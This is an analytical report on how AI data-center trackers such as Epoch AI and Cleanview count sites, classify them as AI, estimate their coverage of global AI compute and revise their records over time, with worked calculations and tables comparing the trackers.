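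New construction can't explain most of that change. The number of operating data centers alone rose by 668, from 751 to 1,419. By Cleanview's dates, the US went from 351 operating buildings in 2016 to 1,262 in 2026, or about 91 more a year, so adding 668 would take about seven years. The change probably reflects a different unit of counting and newly found buildings, though the published counts don't show how much each contributed.

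The June list called its entries both "data centers" and "projects" without defining either term. The entries were apparently a mixture of buildings, phases and campuses. One planned entry, in Millard County, Utah, had 9,700 MW, far too much for a single building. Fermi America had two entries in Carson County, Texas, with 6,000 and 5,000 MW, which look like two phases of its Matador campus. The June list also had more entries than the 1,532 campuses in the November list, so not all of them were campuses. The November figures are easier to interpret because Cleanview now publishes separate counts for buildings and campuses.

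Two trackers can also have nearly the same total but very different lists. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) used Data Center Map's figures from 19 February 2026. Its regional counts add up to 3,068 existing and 1,556 planned data centers, or 4,624 in all, 32 more than Cleanview's November total. But Cleanview had fewer than half as many operating data centers (1,419) and about twice as many that weren't yet running (3,173). Many of Data Center Map's entries are small facilities or rooms within shared buildings, while many of Cleanview's are separate buildings on planned campuses. The nine months between the counts may account for some of the difference, but not for Cleanview's smaller number of operating sites.

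The choice of tracker can even change how two states compare.

| Source | Virginia | Texas | Virginia's count relative to Texas's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, buildings at every stage, November 2026 | 852 | 808 | 1.05 times |
| Pew Research Center, existing and planned, February 2026 | 685 | 466 | 1.5 times |
| Kadoa, physical sites | 591 | 172 | 3.4 times |

The two states have almost the same number of data centers in one count, but Virginia has more than three times as many in another. Kadoa builds its list partly from building permits, so it may miss more sites in places that don't publish permits. Cleanview lists planned buildings as separate entries, which raises its total for any state where developers have proposed very large campuses.

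Kadoa notes that published US counts range from roughly 1,400 to over 4,000 and attributes the spread to whether compilers count colocation suites and server rooms separately. The counts also differ in whether they include planned buildings. Cleanview's count of operating buildings is close to the low end, while its total including planned buildings is over 4,000.

### Deciding whether a site is for AI

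Visual clues such as cooling units and backup generators help Epoch's analysts tell a data center from a warehouse. They are much less useful for distinguishing an AI data center from an ordinary cloud one, which also needs cooling and backup power. The 2024 cut-off is a rough filter, because newer buildings are more likely to suit AI.

A data center's purpose can change after it opens. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. At the time, Epoch expected its power to grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. A strict cut-off based on when a site first opened would have excluded Prometheus, one of Meta's most important AI campuses, so Epoch needs either the exceptions in its rule or a start date based on the AI buildings.

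Aterio instead added a field that classifies data centers by primary use, with AI as one category. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) used this field in *Certificates without Electrons* to study how AI model releases affect power grids near data centers. In one part of the study, they used power quality data from 72 electric utilities and counted a utility as affected by AI if at least one AI data center operated in its territory.

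Under that rule, one wrong label could move a whole utility from the comparison group into the affected group. The power-quality data covers 2022 to 2025, so if a label describes only a site's present use, a campus like Prometheus would count as an AI site for years before it became one. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that companies may train models at third-party cloud sites that the researchers' inventory doesn't link to them.

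#### The inventory of 9,946 facilities

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, November 2026) describes a worldwide inventory of 9,946 data centers. The researchers compiled it from 14,939 web pages, including pages from operators, governments and utilities, and used commercial directories to find sites and cross-check records. To identify AI sites, they examined 2,280 pieces of evidence about 451 candidate observations, of which 181 (40%) met their test for AI-specific or AI-optimized deployment.

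The inventory lists the other 270 sites as unresolved rather than non-AI, because a lack of public evidence may only mean that the operator kept quiet. Classifying them as conventional would have treated secrecy as evidence that a site was not used for AI, and would have biased the inventory towards companies that publicise their hardware. The figure of 181 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many AI sites exist.

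Xie and colleagues then used the confirmed sites to look for others. They trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, a model that combines many small decision trees, on features such as power capacity, rack density, liquid cooling and PUE. They derived simple threshold rules from the model. They count a facility as AI-oriented if site-level evidence confirms AI hardware, AI workloads or purpose-built infrastructure, or if its recorded features satisfy the rules.

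To test a rule, they calculated its enrichment:

enrichment = share of selected facilities with public AI evidence ÷ share of all test facilities with such evidence

If 4% of the facilities in a test group have public evidence of AI, and 20% of those selected by the rule do, the enrichment is 20 ÷ 4 = 5. The test groups contained companies absent from the model's training data, so a rule couldn't score well just by selecting one company's standard building. The test can show only that a rule finds more sites like the ones companies have already disclosed, not how many secret AI sites it misses, because those have no public evidence to score against.

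For borderline facilities, the researchers reran the classification 5,000 times with slight changes and recorded how often each facility ended up in the AI group. A facility placed in that group 3,000 times would get a weight of 0.6, and 60% of its electricity would count towards the AI total. Confirmed facilities get a weight of 1. The researchers caution that the weight is neither a fully calibrated probability that a site is for AI nor the share of its electricity that AI uses.

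That caution matters for mixed sites, which their definition includes. If a cloud campus with one confirmed AI hall has a single record, all of its electricity counts as AI electricity. This would make the AI total too high, while any AI sites that the rules miss would make it too low. It isn't clear which error is larger.

The inventory has 391 AI-oriented facilities by 2030, or 4% of all its facilities but 29% of their power capacity. Since only 181 candidate observations had direct evidence, more than half of the 391 probably qualified on their recorded features. Xie and colleagues attribute the high share of capacity to the sites' larger size. But power capacity and size also help a facility qualify as AI-oriented, so the selection rule may account for some of the difference.

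### Narrow or broad

A narrow rule lets a small team check every entry. Epoch lists fewer than 100 sites, so its analysts can check each one, which they couldn't do for Cleanview's 4,592 buildings or Data Center Map's 13,525 listings. Epoch's entries are also easier to compare, because each has an estimate of IT power and nearly all have one of computing capacity. A short list of checked sites is more useful for comparing two companies' AI computing power than several thousand buildings of unknown purpose.

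A rule that starts with the largest new AI sites tends to miss small data centers, older buildings with new chips, and crypto mines that switch to AI. Cleanview's June list, for example, included a 391 MW site in Denton County, Texas, that opened in 2022. Its developer, Core Scientific, began as a crypto miner and now builds data centers for CoreWeave. When a crypto mine switches to AI, a tracker that looks only for AI sites has to discover it, whereas one that already covers crypto mines only has to update its record.

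A broad tracker is more useful for some purposes, provided that someone removes duplicates and doubtful projects. A utility planning new power lines, for example, needs to know about a 300 MW bitcoin mine as much as a 300 MW AI campus. But a reader who treated every entry as an AI site would badly overstate AI's electricity use.

A broad tracker could avoid much of this conflict by marking each site as confirmed AI, confirmed non-AI or unresolved, and recording the date and source of the evidence. Users who need a narrow list could then take only the confirmed AI sites, and those worried about omissions could start with the largest unresolved ones. An "unresolved" category wouldn't force mixed campuses into a yes-or-no label, which Cleanview has good reason to avoid.

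## Estimating how much of the world's AI compute a tracker covers

A tracker can describe every site on its list accurately and still miss most of the world's AI chips. Measuring its coverage requires an estimate of the world's total AI computing capacity, including capacity that nobody has located. Epoch AI has estimated this total, and calculates that its database covers 46% of the AI computing capacity in use on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

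### How the calculation works

Coverage is a fraction:

coverage = H100e at tracked sites that are operating ÷ (H100e of all AI chips sold − H100e not yet installed)

The numerator of the coverage ratio comes from the tracker and excludes sites under construction. When AIAIAI.FYI copied the database on 18 November, 76 of the 96 sites were operating. The denominator comes from Chip Sales, a separate Epoch dataset that estimates how many AI chips each maker has sold. Epoch leaves out the latest three months of sales to allow time for installation, the same lag it assumes for individual sites.

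For 31 March 2026, Epoch AI counted 5.2 million H100e at operating sites and 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025:

5.2 million ÷ 20.2 million = 26%

Anyone can recalculate the numerator, because Epoch AI offers its records as a downloadable file. In the data published with the March estimate, the latest entries for each site up to 31 March total about 4.9 million H100e, which would make the share 24%. Later edits to the records may explain the difference from the March estimate. The data also contains a leftover row called "TEST for cooling quantities" that duplicates Google Omaha, but it would add only about 65,000 H100e.

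The world's total AI compute, the denominator in this estimate, is harder to check. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips from revenue and likely selling prices. For Google's chips, it uses the supplier Broadcom's comments about its earnings and a model of production costs. Amazon has disclosed volumes for its Trainium2 chip. For Huawei, Epoch combines analysts' estimates.

The three-month lag has a large effect because the total grows so fast. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, using no lag would raise the denominator to about 27 million H100e and lower the March share to 19%. A six-month lag would lower the denominator to 15 million and raise the share to 35%.

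### From 15% to 46%

Epoch AI gave its first coverage figure when it launched the database and another in September 2026. The July figures in the table come from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

| Date | Sites in the database | Tracked H100e | World H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | 2.5 million | About 15 million | About 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | 56 in the accompanying data | 5.2 million | 20.2 million | 26% |
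| July 2026 | More than 60 | About 12 million | Not given | About 27% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | Not given | Not given | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 at the end of November | Not given | Not given | 46% |

Dividing the November figures gives nearly 17%, although both are round numbers. The July figures are less consistent. If 12 million H100e is 27% of the world total, that total was 44 million, but assuming a three-month lag and 3.3-fold annual growth gives only about 30 million. The 12 million may include chips planned for unfinished buildings, or the 27% may be an older estimate paired with a newer total.

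Rough arithmetic can fill in the December row. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world total grew between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year, it would have risen from 20.2 million H100e to between 37 and 45 million by early September, three months before the estimate. At 46% coverage, tracked sites would have 17 to 21 million H100e. Those sites have 15.7 GW of IT power, so they would need an average of about 1,090 H100e per megawatt for the lower figure and 1,310 for the higher one. Abilene has 1,240 per megawatt and newer chips than many of the other sites, so the lower end is more plausible.

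The share of compute that Epoch covers can rise without Epoch finding more sites, because the sites it already tracks grow. In the data from the first half of 2026, the tracked sites go from about 4.9 million H100e on 31 March to an expected 9.4 million on 1 July, with no sites added to the list. The world total also grows, so if the tracked sites had stayed at 5.2 million, coverage would have fallen to between 12 and 14% by December.

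New entries can add little to a tracker's total. When the Epoch AI list grew from 96 to 99 sites in late November, its total IT power rose by about 600 MW, from 15.1 to 15.7 GW. Growth at Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus accounts for at least 500 MW of that. Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW. Prometheus rose by at least 200 MW, from at most 473 MW to 676 MW. The 473 MW limit follows from its absence from the five largest sites in the 96-site list.

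Epoch AI also sometimes revises its estimates for individual sites. On 28 October, it raised Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e, which by itself increased worldwide coverage by more than half a percentage point. A week later, it cut Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Wuhu's power hardly changed, but Epoch now believed the campus held a different mix of chips.

A larger world total lowers the tracker's share. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of just over 15 million H100e. The March calculation used 20.2 million for chips sold by the end of 2025. The January figure may have covered fewer months of sales, or Epoch may have raised its estimate. With a total of 15 million, the March share would have been 35%.

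The list of chip makers counted in the world total can also change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* named Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch seems to have since added Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Adding a maker raises the total, which lowers the tracker's share unless the tracker also covers sites that use that maker's chips.

### Why the interval is so wide

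The interval extends 16 percentage points below the 46% estimate and 33 above it. It is much more even as a ratio, running from the estimate divided by about 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.7. The lopsidedness in percentage points comes from dividing by an uncertain world total. If that total is a third smaller than Epoch thinks, the share rises to 69%, and if it is a third larger, the share falls to 35%.

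Errors at individual sites probably explain little of the width of the range. For most sites, Epoch expects its estimate of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80% of the time. If 76 equally large sites had independent errors of that size, the estimated total would be within about 6% of the true total 90% of the time. A few very large sites make up much of the actual total, which might widen the margin to 10 or 15%.

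The rest probably comes from errors that don't average out. In the numerator, a mistake about which chips a company bought affects the estimates for all of that company's sites. In the denominator, a wrong price for an Nvidia chip changes the estimated number sold, and a wrong lag shifts the whole total. The numerator and denominator also aren't fully independent. Epoch uses information about large Trainium data centers to estimate Amazon's chip volumes, so an error in that information could affect both and partly cancel.

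Multiplying Epoch's tracked total by about 2.2 gives an estimate of the world's AI compute. The 90% interval for the multiplier is 1.3 to 3.3.

### The largest sites and the total

On 31 March 2026, the five largest operating sites in the database, including New Carlisle, the largest known site at the time, had a combined capacity of about 2.1 million H100e. That was more than 40% of the tracked total but only about 10% of the world's AI compute, so a tracker that listed only those five would have missed most of it.

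Epoch believes that its data includes most of the data centers that have held or will hold the record for computing capacity between 2024 and 2028, but that at least one is probably missing, perhaps a large facility outside the United States. Epoch can therefore use the database to estimate how fast the computing capacity of the largest site is growing, which it puts at 3.3-fold a year. When it simulated errors in the data, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. The missing half of the world's compute affects this trend only if it includes a site bigger than the record holder at the time.

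Every site missing from a database lowers its total for a country. If the missing sites are mostly small, the database will also overstate the average size of an AI data center. Chip purchases are a better starting point for estimating a company's total, because they include chips whose location is unknown. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

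### What is probably missing

Small sites are the most obvious gap. Epoch AI uses a rough threshold of 100 MW of IT power at full build-out for US sites, and smaller data centers are also harder to find. But there would have to be many small sites to account for all the missing compute. If the world had 37 million H100e, the missing 54% would be about 20 million. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, that is equivalent to 400 sites of 50 MW each. Some larger sites are probably missing too.

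Older buildings refitted for AI are another likely gap, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Its chip-sales data counts Nvidia's chips from 2022 and Google's from 2023, so chips in older buildings are included in the world total but often excluded from the tracked total. At 3.3-fold annual growth, all the chips sold before 2024 come to about 1.9 million H100e, or around 5% of the late-2026 total, but new chips in old buildings could account for much more.

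Leased halls are hard to assess from satellite images because one set of cooling equipment may serve several tenants. The copy of the data at Globaia lists 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s for xAI's space in the QTS building in Atlanta, but a satellite image couldn't show which tenant had them.

Coverage is also likely to be worse where governments publish few permits. Epoch AI assessed Huawei's Horinger campus using satellite images, its cooling model, company disclosures, and information about which chips were available and how efficient they are. Analysts can still measure a finished building this way, but they are less likely to learn about it before construction or find out how large it will become.

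### Coverage by country

Customs records give an independent estimate of where the chips went. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so their exports appear in these records (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). By this method, about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are slower on average.

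The table applies the shares since 2022 to the 20.2 million H100e in the March calculation and compares the results with the sites in Epoch's data for the same date.

| Place | Tracked H100e | Estimated total H100e | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 million | 14.5 million | 31% |
| China | 0.13 million | 2.0 million | 6% |
| Elsewhere | 0.32 million | 3.6 million | 9% |
| World | 4.9 million | 20.2 million | 24% |

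About 91% of the tracked compute was in the United States, compared with 72% in the customs data. The lower size threshold abroad had not made up for the database's American focus. The only operating foreign sites in the database were Alibaba's in Zhangbei, DayOne's in the Malaysian state of Johor and Oracle's on the Indonesian island of Batam.

Epoch has since added more foreign sites, so the gap may have narrowed. But Horinger and Wuhu, two of the Chinese additions, together have only about 134,000 H100e. China's total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of the country's compute.

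Epoch AI's older GPU Clusters dataset gave a different mix, with about three-quarters of its tracked performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. Epoch AI considered the dataset's overall distribution broadly representative despite its low coverage. Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more cautious with Epoch's cluster data, treating the Chinese figures as a lower bound and leaving China out of their chart of planned capacity. A country's share of a tracker's list depends partly on where the tracker's researchers have looked, so customs data is a better guide to the national mix.

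### A comparable test for other trackers

The paid trackers advertise how many facilities they list, but a count of 6,000 doesn't show how many are missing. SynMax's figure of more than 95% is a share of its partner's list, so it doesn't account for sites the partner missed. Official company figures can't fill the gap either, because the largest cloud companies don't disclose how many data centers they have built or how much capacity is available, according to the newsletter Where's Your Ed At.

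SemiAnalysis could publish a figure similar to Epoch's, since it already compares site capacity with the power that chip shipments will need. It would have to state the date, the assumed installation lag and the share of each cloud building that it counts as AI.

Chip sales can't be used to estimate the coverage of a tracker such as Cleanview, which also includes ordinary data centers and crypto mines. A random audit would work better. Independent researchers could pick counties at random, including rural ones and some with poor online records, and search each thoroughly for data centers above a set size. If they found 2,000 MW of operating capacity and the tracker already listed 1,700 MW of it, the tracker's coverage in the sample would be 85%.

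A cheaper method, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two lists of the same kind of site:

estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both

If one tracker lists 600 sites, another lists 500, and 400 are on both, the estimated total is 600 × 500 ÷ 400 = 750 sites, of which the first tracker covers 80%. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. If the trackers share leads or both favour large, well-publicised campuses, this assumption fails and the formula overstates their coverage.

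Planned projects need a different test because nobody knows how many there are. A tracker could report what share of the data center capacity that opened this year was already on its list a year earlier.

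## Telling how current a record is and why it changed

The date on a data-center record shows when the tracker last edited it, but the newest evidence behind the record may be months older. A figure can also change for different reasons. If a campus has 200 MW more in this month's download than in last month's, a building may have opened, the analysts may have just learned about one that opened months earlier, or they may have changed an assumption.

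### How often the trackers update

The trackers' schedules range from daily to quarterly. Aterio (2026) says it updates its subscription dataset daily, and it publishes a free summary each month. SynMax's *Construction momentum on projects* (2026) describes weekly site reviews by analysts.

| Tracker | How often the data changes | What non-subscribers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Whenever analysts finish a change | All the data, with a changelog by site |
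| SemiAnalysis | Quarterly | Some figures in articles |
| Cleanview | Daily | Current totals and the date of the last update |
| Aterio | Daily | A monthly summary of major developments |
| Data Center Map | Daily | Current listings |
| SynMax | Weekly | A newsletter about selected sites |

Epoch AI automatically generates a changelog from its dataset. The changelog lists only major changes, sorted into "Buildout progress", "Revisions" and "Newly added", and had 404 entries by 6 November 2026. Epoch AI also keeps a manually written changelog that explains some of the changes.

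SemiAnalysis sends its subscribers notes and webinars with each quarterly release. Fixed releases are easier to cite because everyone who uses the same release has the same numbers, but they go out of date quickly. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a total that was exact on release day would be about a quarter too low three months later, unless the reader switched to the model's forecast for the new quarter.

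A tracker can update daily without checking every site each day. Between 6 and 9 November 2026, Cleanview's count rose by 15 buildings, from 4,592 to 4,607, and only one of the 15 was operating. The satellite images on the same page dated from July, August and October.

Aterio's March 2026 summary, published on 5 March, included an image from three days earlier of land clearing at Project Horizon, a campus of about 2 GW near Fort Stockton, Texas. It also reported that Google had confirmed a data center in Pine Island, Minnesota, which Aterio had been following since October, so anyone reading only the free summaries might have learned about that site months after paying customers did.

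Data Center Map is edited daily, but it warns that some records will always be out of date. It also says that its stages, from "land banked" to "operational", are only indicative because it is hard to track when a site moves from one to the next.

A new entry can also be one of the least checked. In May 2026, SynMax added 20 campuses in 12 countries, with about 14.4 GW of planned capacity. Its analysts had begun reviewing several, and the rest were just entering the weekly cycle.

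### Why a new file can hold an old observation

The *Overview* of Epoch AI's older database, GPU Clusters, describes the download file as "refreshed daily", but Epoch AI last updated the database on 13 March 2026. Someone who downloads it in December gets a file made that day from data that is almost nine months old.

Individual records in the newer database have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 2* (2026), Epoch edited the record for that Virginia campus in June, when the newest high-resolution image in it was more than four months old. In Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026), the gap between the edit and the newest such image was about a month.

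| Epoch AI record | Last edited | Newest high-resolution image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTS Richmond 2 | 23 June 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 130 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 1 November 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 97 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 6 November 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 78 days |
| Colossus 2, August version | 12 August 2026 | 23 June 2026 | 50 days |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 23 November 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 32 days |

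An old image matters less at a finished site. Epoch expects no further growth at QTS Richmond 2, so its 180 MW figure may stay correct for years. But Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 MW within three weeks in November, so an image from September would have been a poor guide to that site.

Analysts can get free, coarse images about every three days, according to Epoch AI, but clouds sometimes hide the site. Sharper images are available only sporadically. The Federation of American Scientists says commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and that older images are easier to obtain than new ones.

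If each image covers 5 square kilometres at $15 to $300 per square kilometre, it costs $75 to $1,500. Photographing Epoch's 99 sites every week would take 5,148 images a year and cost between about $390,000 and $7.7 million. Most of those images would show little change from the week before.

Permits and other filings also appear at intervals and can lag behind construction. Epoch AI cautions that when a site first exceeds 1 GW in its data, the true capacity may already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW.

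A company's statement may be newer than any image or permit, but it can still be wrong about the current state of a site. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from 3 April and found that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations. The visible steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a tracker that copied the announcement would have put construction months ahead of its actual progress.

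Some companies call a site "operational" from the day it first draws power, and others from the day its computing clusters come online.

### Forecasts that turn into current figures

A site's listed current capacity can also change without anyone newly checking the site or editing its record. Epoch's timelines include rows with future dates, and Epoch AI's *Records* defines current capacity as the most recent value as of today's date. When a forecast row's date arrives, the database therefore counts its megawatts as current.

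In October 2026, the first three buildings at QTS Cedar Rapids looked finished and had all their chillers. Many cars and trucks were still parked beside them, so Epoch AI concluded that crews were still testing equipment and recorded 0 MW. The next row, dated 31 December 2026, lists 448 MW, based on the progress visible in October and a QTS spokesperson's statement from July 2025 that the first phase would be finished in late 2026. Unless the analysts change that row, the site's recorded power will rise from 0 to 448 MW on that date, adding almost 3% to the database's total IT power.

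Such forecasts have often been too early. At launch in November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. Later records allow a check on three of them:

- **Colossus 2:** Epoch expected it to pass 1 GW in February. It had only 490 MW of IT power in early April, and 946 MW by mid-June.
- **Meta Prometheus:** Epoch expected May. At the end of November the campus had 676 MW of IT power, which is less than 1 GW of facility power even at a peak PUE of 1.4.
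- **Stargate Abilene:** Epoch expected July. Its records now put the date at 1 November, and that date is itself an estimate.

Part of the shortfall at Prometheus may come from a decision about which buildings to count. In April, Epoch AI removed five ordinary data centers and a tent building from the campus record after an industry expert said they didn't hold the AI chips that Epoch had assumed. This lowered the recorded final computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, although nothing at the site had changed.

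### Two increases at Abilene

Epoch's changelog lists two large increases in Stargate Abilene's IT power within five days. The entry for 28 October 2026, under "Revisions", raises it from 421 to 618 MW. The entry for 1 November, under "Buildout progress", raises it from 618 to 824 MW. From the labels alone, a reader might take the first for a correction and the second for construction that analysts had observed.

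In fact, the first increase was mostly real growth that Epoch recorded late. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings were in the customer's hands. Epoch AI logged the change 48 days later, and its timeline now dates the fifth and sixth buildings to the day of Oracle's call. It also lowered its estimate for each building from about 105 to 103 MW. The increase therefore has two parts:

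- two more buildings at 103 MW each: +206 MW
- the first four buildings at 412 MW instead of 421 MW: −9 MW
- net change: +197 MW

The second increase, from 618 MW to 824 MW, has weaker evidence behind it than the first. Epoch AI cites no image or company statement that shows the last two buildings running. In April, its analysts moved the expected date for these buildings from July to November, and the forecast row took effect on 1 November.

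Late additions also change the capacity the database lists for past dates. Someone who downloaded the data in early October would have found 421 MW as Abilene's current capacity, but the November version of the timeline has 618 MW for the same date. A chart of saved "current" values would show the increase in late October, while a chart of the revised timeline would show it on 10 September. The buildings may have started running before either date, since Oracle said only that it had delivered them by then.

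#### Sorting two weeks of changes

A reader can sort the rest of the changelog the same way. The table totals the major changes Epoch AI logged between 26 October and 6 November 2026 at sites already in the database, and splits the Abilene revision into its two parts.

| Kind of change | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Logged as buildout progress | +625 MW | +661,000 H100e |
| Abilene's fifth and sixth buildings, logged late | +206 MW | +255,000 H100e |
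| Changed estimates at Abilene, Horinger and Wuhu | −25 MW | −52,000 H100e |
| Total | +806 MW | +864,000 H100e |

The 806 MW includes two buildings that Oracle had delivered by early September, so not all of it represents construction in those two weeks. The 625 MW is also a doubtful measure of what opened in that period, because 534 MW of it came from four sites in the United States and China whose entries are all dated 31 October or 1 November. Four campuses are unlikely to have finished a stage within the same two days, so Abilene's date is probably not the only estimate among them.

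### When only the assumed chips change

Epoch AI changed its figures for Huawei's Wuhu campus in eastern China twice within a week. On 1 November 2026, it logged construction progress that raised the campus's IT power from 157 to 199 MW and its computing capacity from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e. On 6 November, a revision cut the computing capacity to 53,000 H100e but lowered the power by only 2 MW.

The difference was in the chips Epoch assumed were inside. It cut its estimate of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips from 100,700 to 22,800. In their place, it added about 33,000 each of Huawei's older 910B and newer 950PR, and 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for sale in China. Wuhu's computing capacity per megawatt of IT power fell from about 490 to 270 H100e.

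A reader who had saved only the figures from 31 October and 6 November would find that Wuhu's power had risen by 25% and its computing capacity had fallen by 30%. When computing capacity changes sharply and power doesn't, the first explanation to check is a new assumption about the chips, before considering a physical change such as Huawei moving its best chips elsewhere.

Epoch AI lowered Horinger's listed computing capacity on the same day, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e. In a report published that day, it put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. By the end of the month, Epoch listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which would make the share about 5.5%. A published comparison can go out of date when either site's record changes.

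#### A speculative owner at Cedar Rapids

The revision for QTS Cedar Rapids, a site with no operating buildings, was much larger. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI set the chip owner to Meta, with the label "speculative". Projected computing capacity fell 39%, from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100e. The changelog entry lists no change in projected power.

Because Epoch infers the chips from the owner's likely purchases, the new projection has 202,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and 196,800 of its newer Rubin chips, while the old one had 325,400 Rubins. The B300s provide the 510,000 H100e that Epoch expects in the first phase, or about 2.5 each. The Rubins provide the remaining 1,741,000, or about 8.8 each. Replacing a Rubin with a B300 therefore cuts that chip's projected computing capacity by more than two-thirds.

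The loss of 1.4 million projected H100e is based on a guess about who owns the chips, and the figure could change again if that guess is wrong.

This revision could also affect how someone judges the industry's growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, starting from 100,000 H100e in September 2024, the record would reach about 4.5 million in November 2027, when Epoch expects the Cedar Rapids campus to be complete. The projection for the campus was within a fifth of that figure before the revision and is now half of it.

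### When the method changes

A revision to a formula can change every row at once. At launch, Epoch AI estimated capital costs at $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware, but it now uses $38 billion per gigawatt. For Abilene, the old rate would give $36.3 billion instead of $31.3 billion. Across the 15.7 GW in the database, the revision lowers the estimated total by about $94 billion, even if no company has spent less.

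Most of the 14% drop in the rate over the year seems to come from a change of unit, so it doesn't show that data centers became 14% cheaper. The launch rate was $44 billion per gigawatt of "server power", while the current rate is per gigawatt of IT power. Dividing the launch rate by 1.14, the overhead Epoch AI now uses to convert between the two, gives $38.6 billion. The cost per gigawatt of facility power was about $30 billion in both versions. The estimated cost of a given building may therefore have hardly changed, but anyone who multiplies a current IT power figure by the launch rate will overstate the cost by about 16%.

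A change to the cost formula is easy to recognise by comparing two saved copies. If every site's cost falls by the same percentage while its power stays the same, the formula has changed. New information about prices or construction would change some sites' costs more than others.

Changes in counting rules are harder to spot because they affect some places more than others. Data Center Map adopted its current method of counting facilities at the end of 2025, so any difference from an older total may partly reflect the new rule. Cleanview's apparent jump during 2026 may also partly reflect a change in counting, because Cleanview began publishing separate counts of buildings and campuses that year.

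### Before comparing two versions

The following steps work best with Epoch's database, because its data and changelog are public. Customers of the paid trackers can follow most of the steps with their own exports.

1. **Record the download date.** Epoch AI's *Overview* (2026) includes an access date in its suggested citation. It also offers a line of code that loads the data from a fixed web address, so an analyst who runs the same script a month later may get different numbers.

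2. **Read the observation date.** Find the newest image, then read the note beside the timeline row that supplies the current figure. If the note describes a building's opening as estimated, treat the figure as a forecast, even if the date has passed.

3. **Check the changelog.** Start with the label, then look in the site's record for the reason. At Abilene, the label "Revisions" covered two newly delivered buildings, and "Buildout progress" covered an estimated date.

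4. **Keep a copy.** Epoch offers its data as a CSV file or as a ZIP package with all the tables. Old copies can settle questions that the current version can't. In the August copy of the Colossus 2 record, the site has 946 MW from June 2026, and the next row is 1,531 MW in February 2027. The 1,246 MW that Epoch listed in late November matches neither row. Its analysts must therefore have added or changed a row, because no forecast in the August copy could have produced that figure by taking effect.

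5. **Separate revisions before reading a trend from two snapshots.** Compare only sites that appear in both copies, since new entries raise the total without any construction. To measure growth, use the dated rows within the newer copy, where the analysts have usually applied the same assumptions to earlier and later dates. Then compare the two copies' figures for the same past date. Any difference between those figures is revision. For Abilene on 1 October 2026, that difference is 197 MW.

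## Comparing trackers on the same campus

On 9 November 2026, Cleanview listed Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer Memphis campus, at 1,836 MW of operating capacity, about twice Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW that week. Cleanview's figure is facility power and Epoch's is IT power, and the two trackers may not have counted the same buildings as running, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

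### How to reconcile two figures

1. Match the site boundary. Find out which buildings each figure covers, and check whether the campus crosses a state line or has a neighbour with its own record.
2. Match the date. Compare figures from the same week if possible, because one update can add hundreds of megawatts.
3. Match the stage. Compare operating capacity with operating capacity and full build-out with full build-out. If the trackers list buildings separately, check which ones each of them counts as running.
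4. Match the unit. Use the tracker's own facility-power figure if there is one. Otherwise, multiply IT power by the peak PUE, and try both 1.2 and 1.4 if it isn't clear which applies.
5. Compare the evidence behind whatever gap remains. A company's statement that it has received six buildings is better evidence than an opening date estimated from typical construction times. A gap smaller than a factor of 1.4 may be ordinary estimation error.

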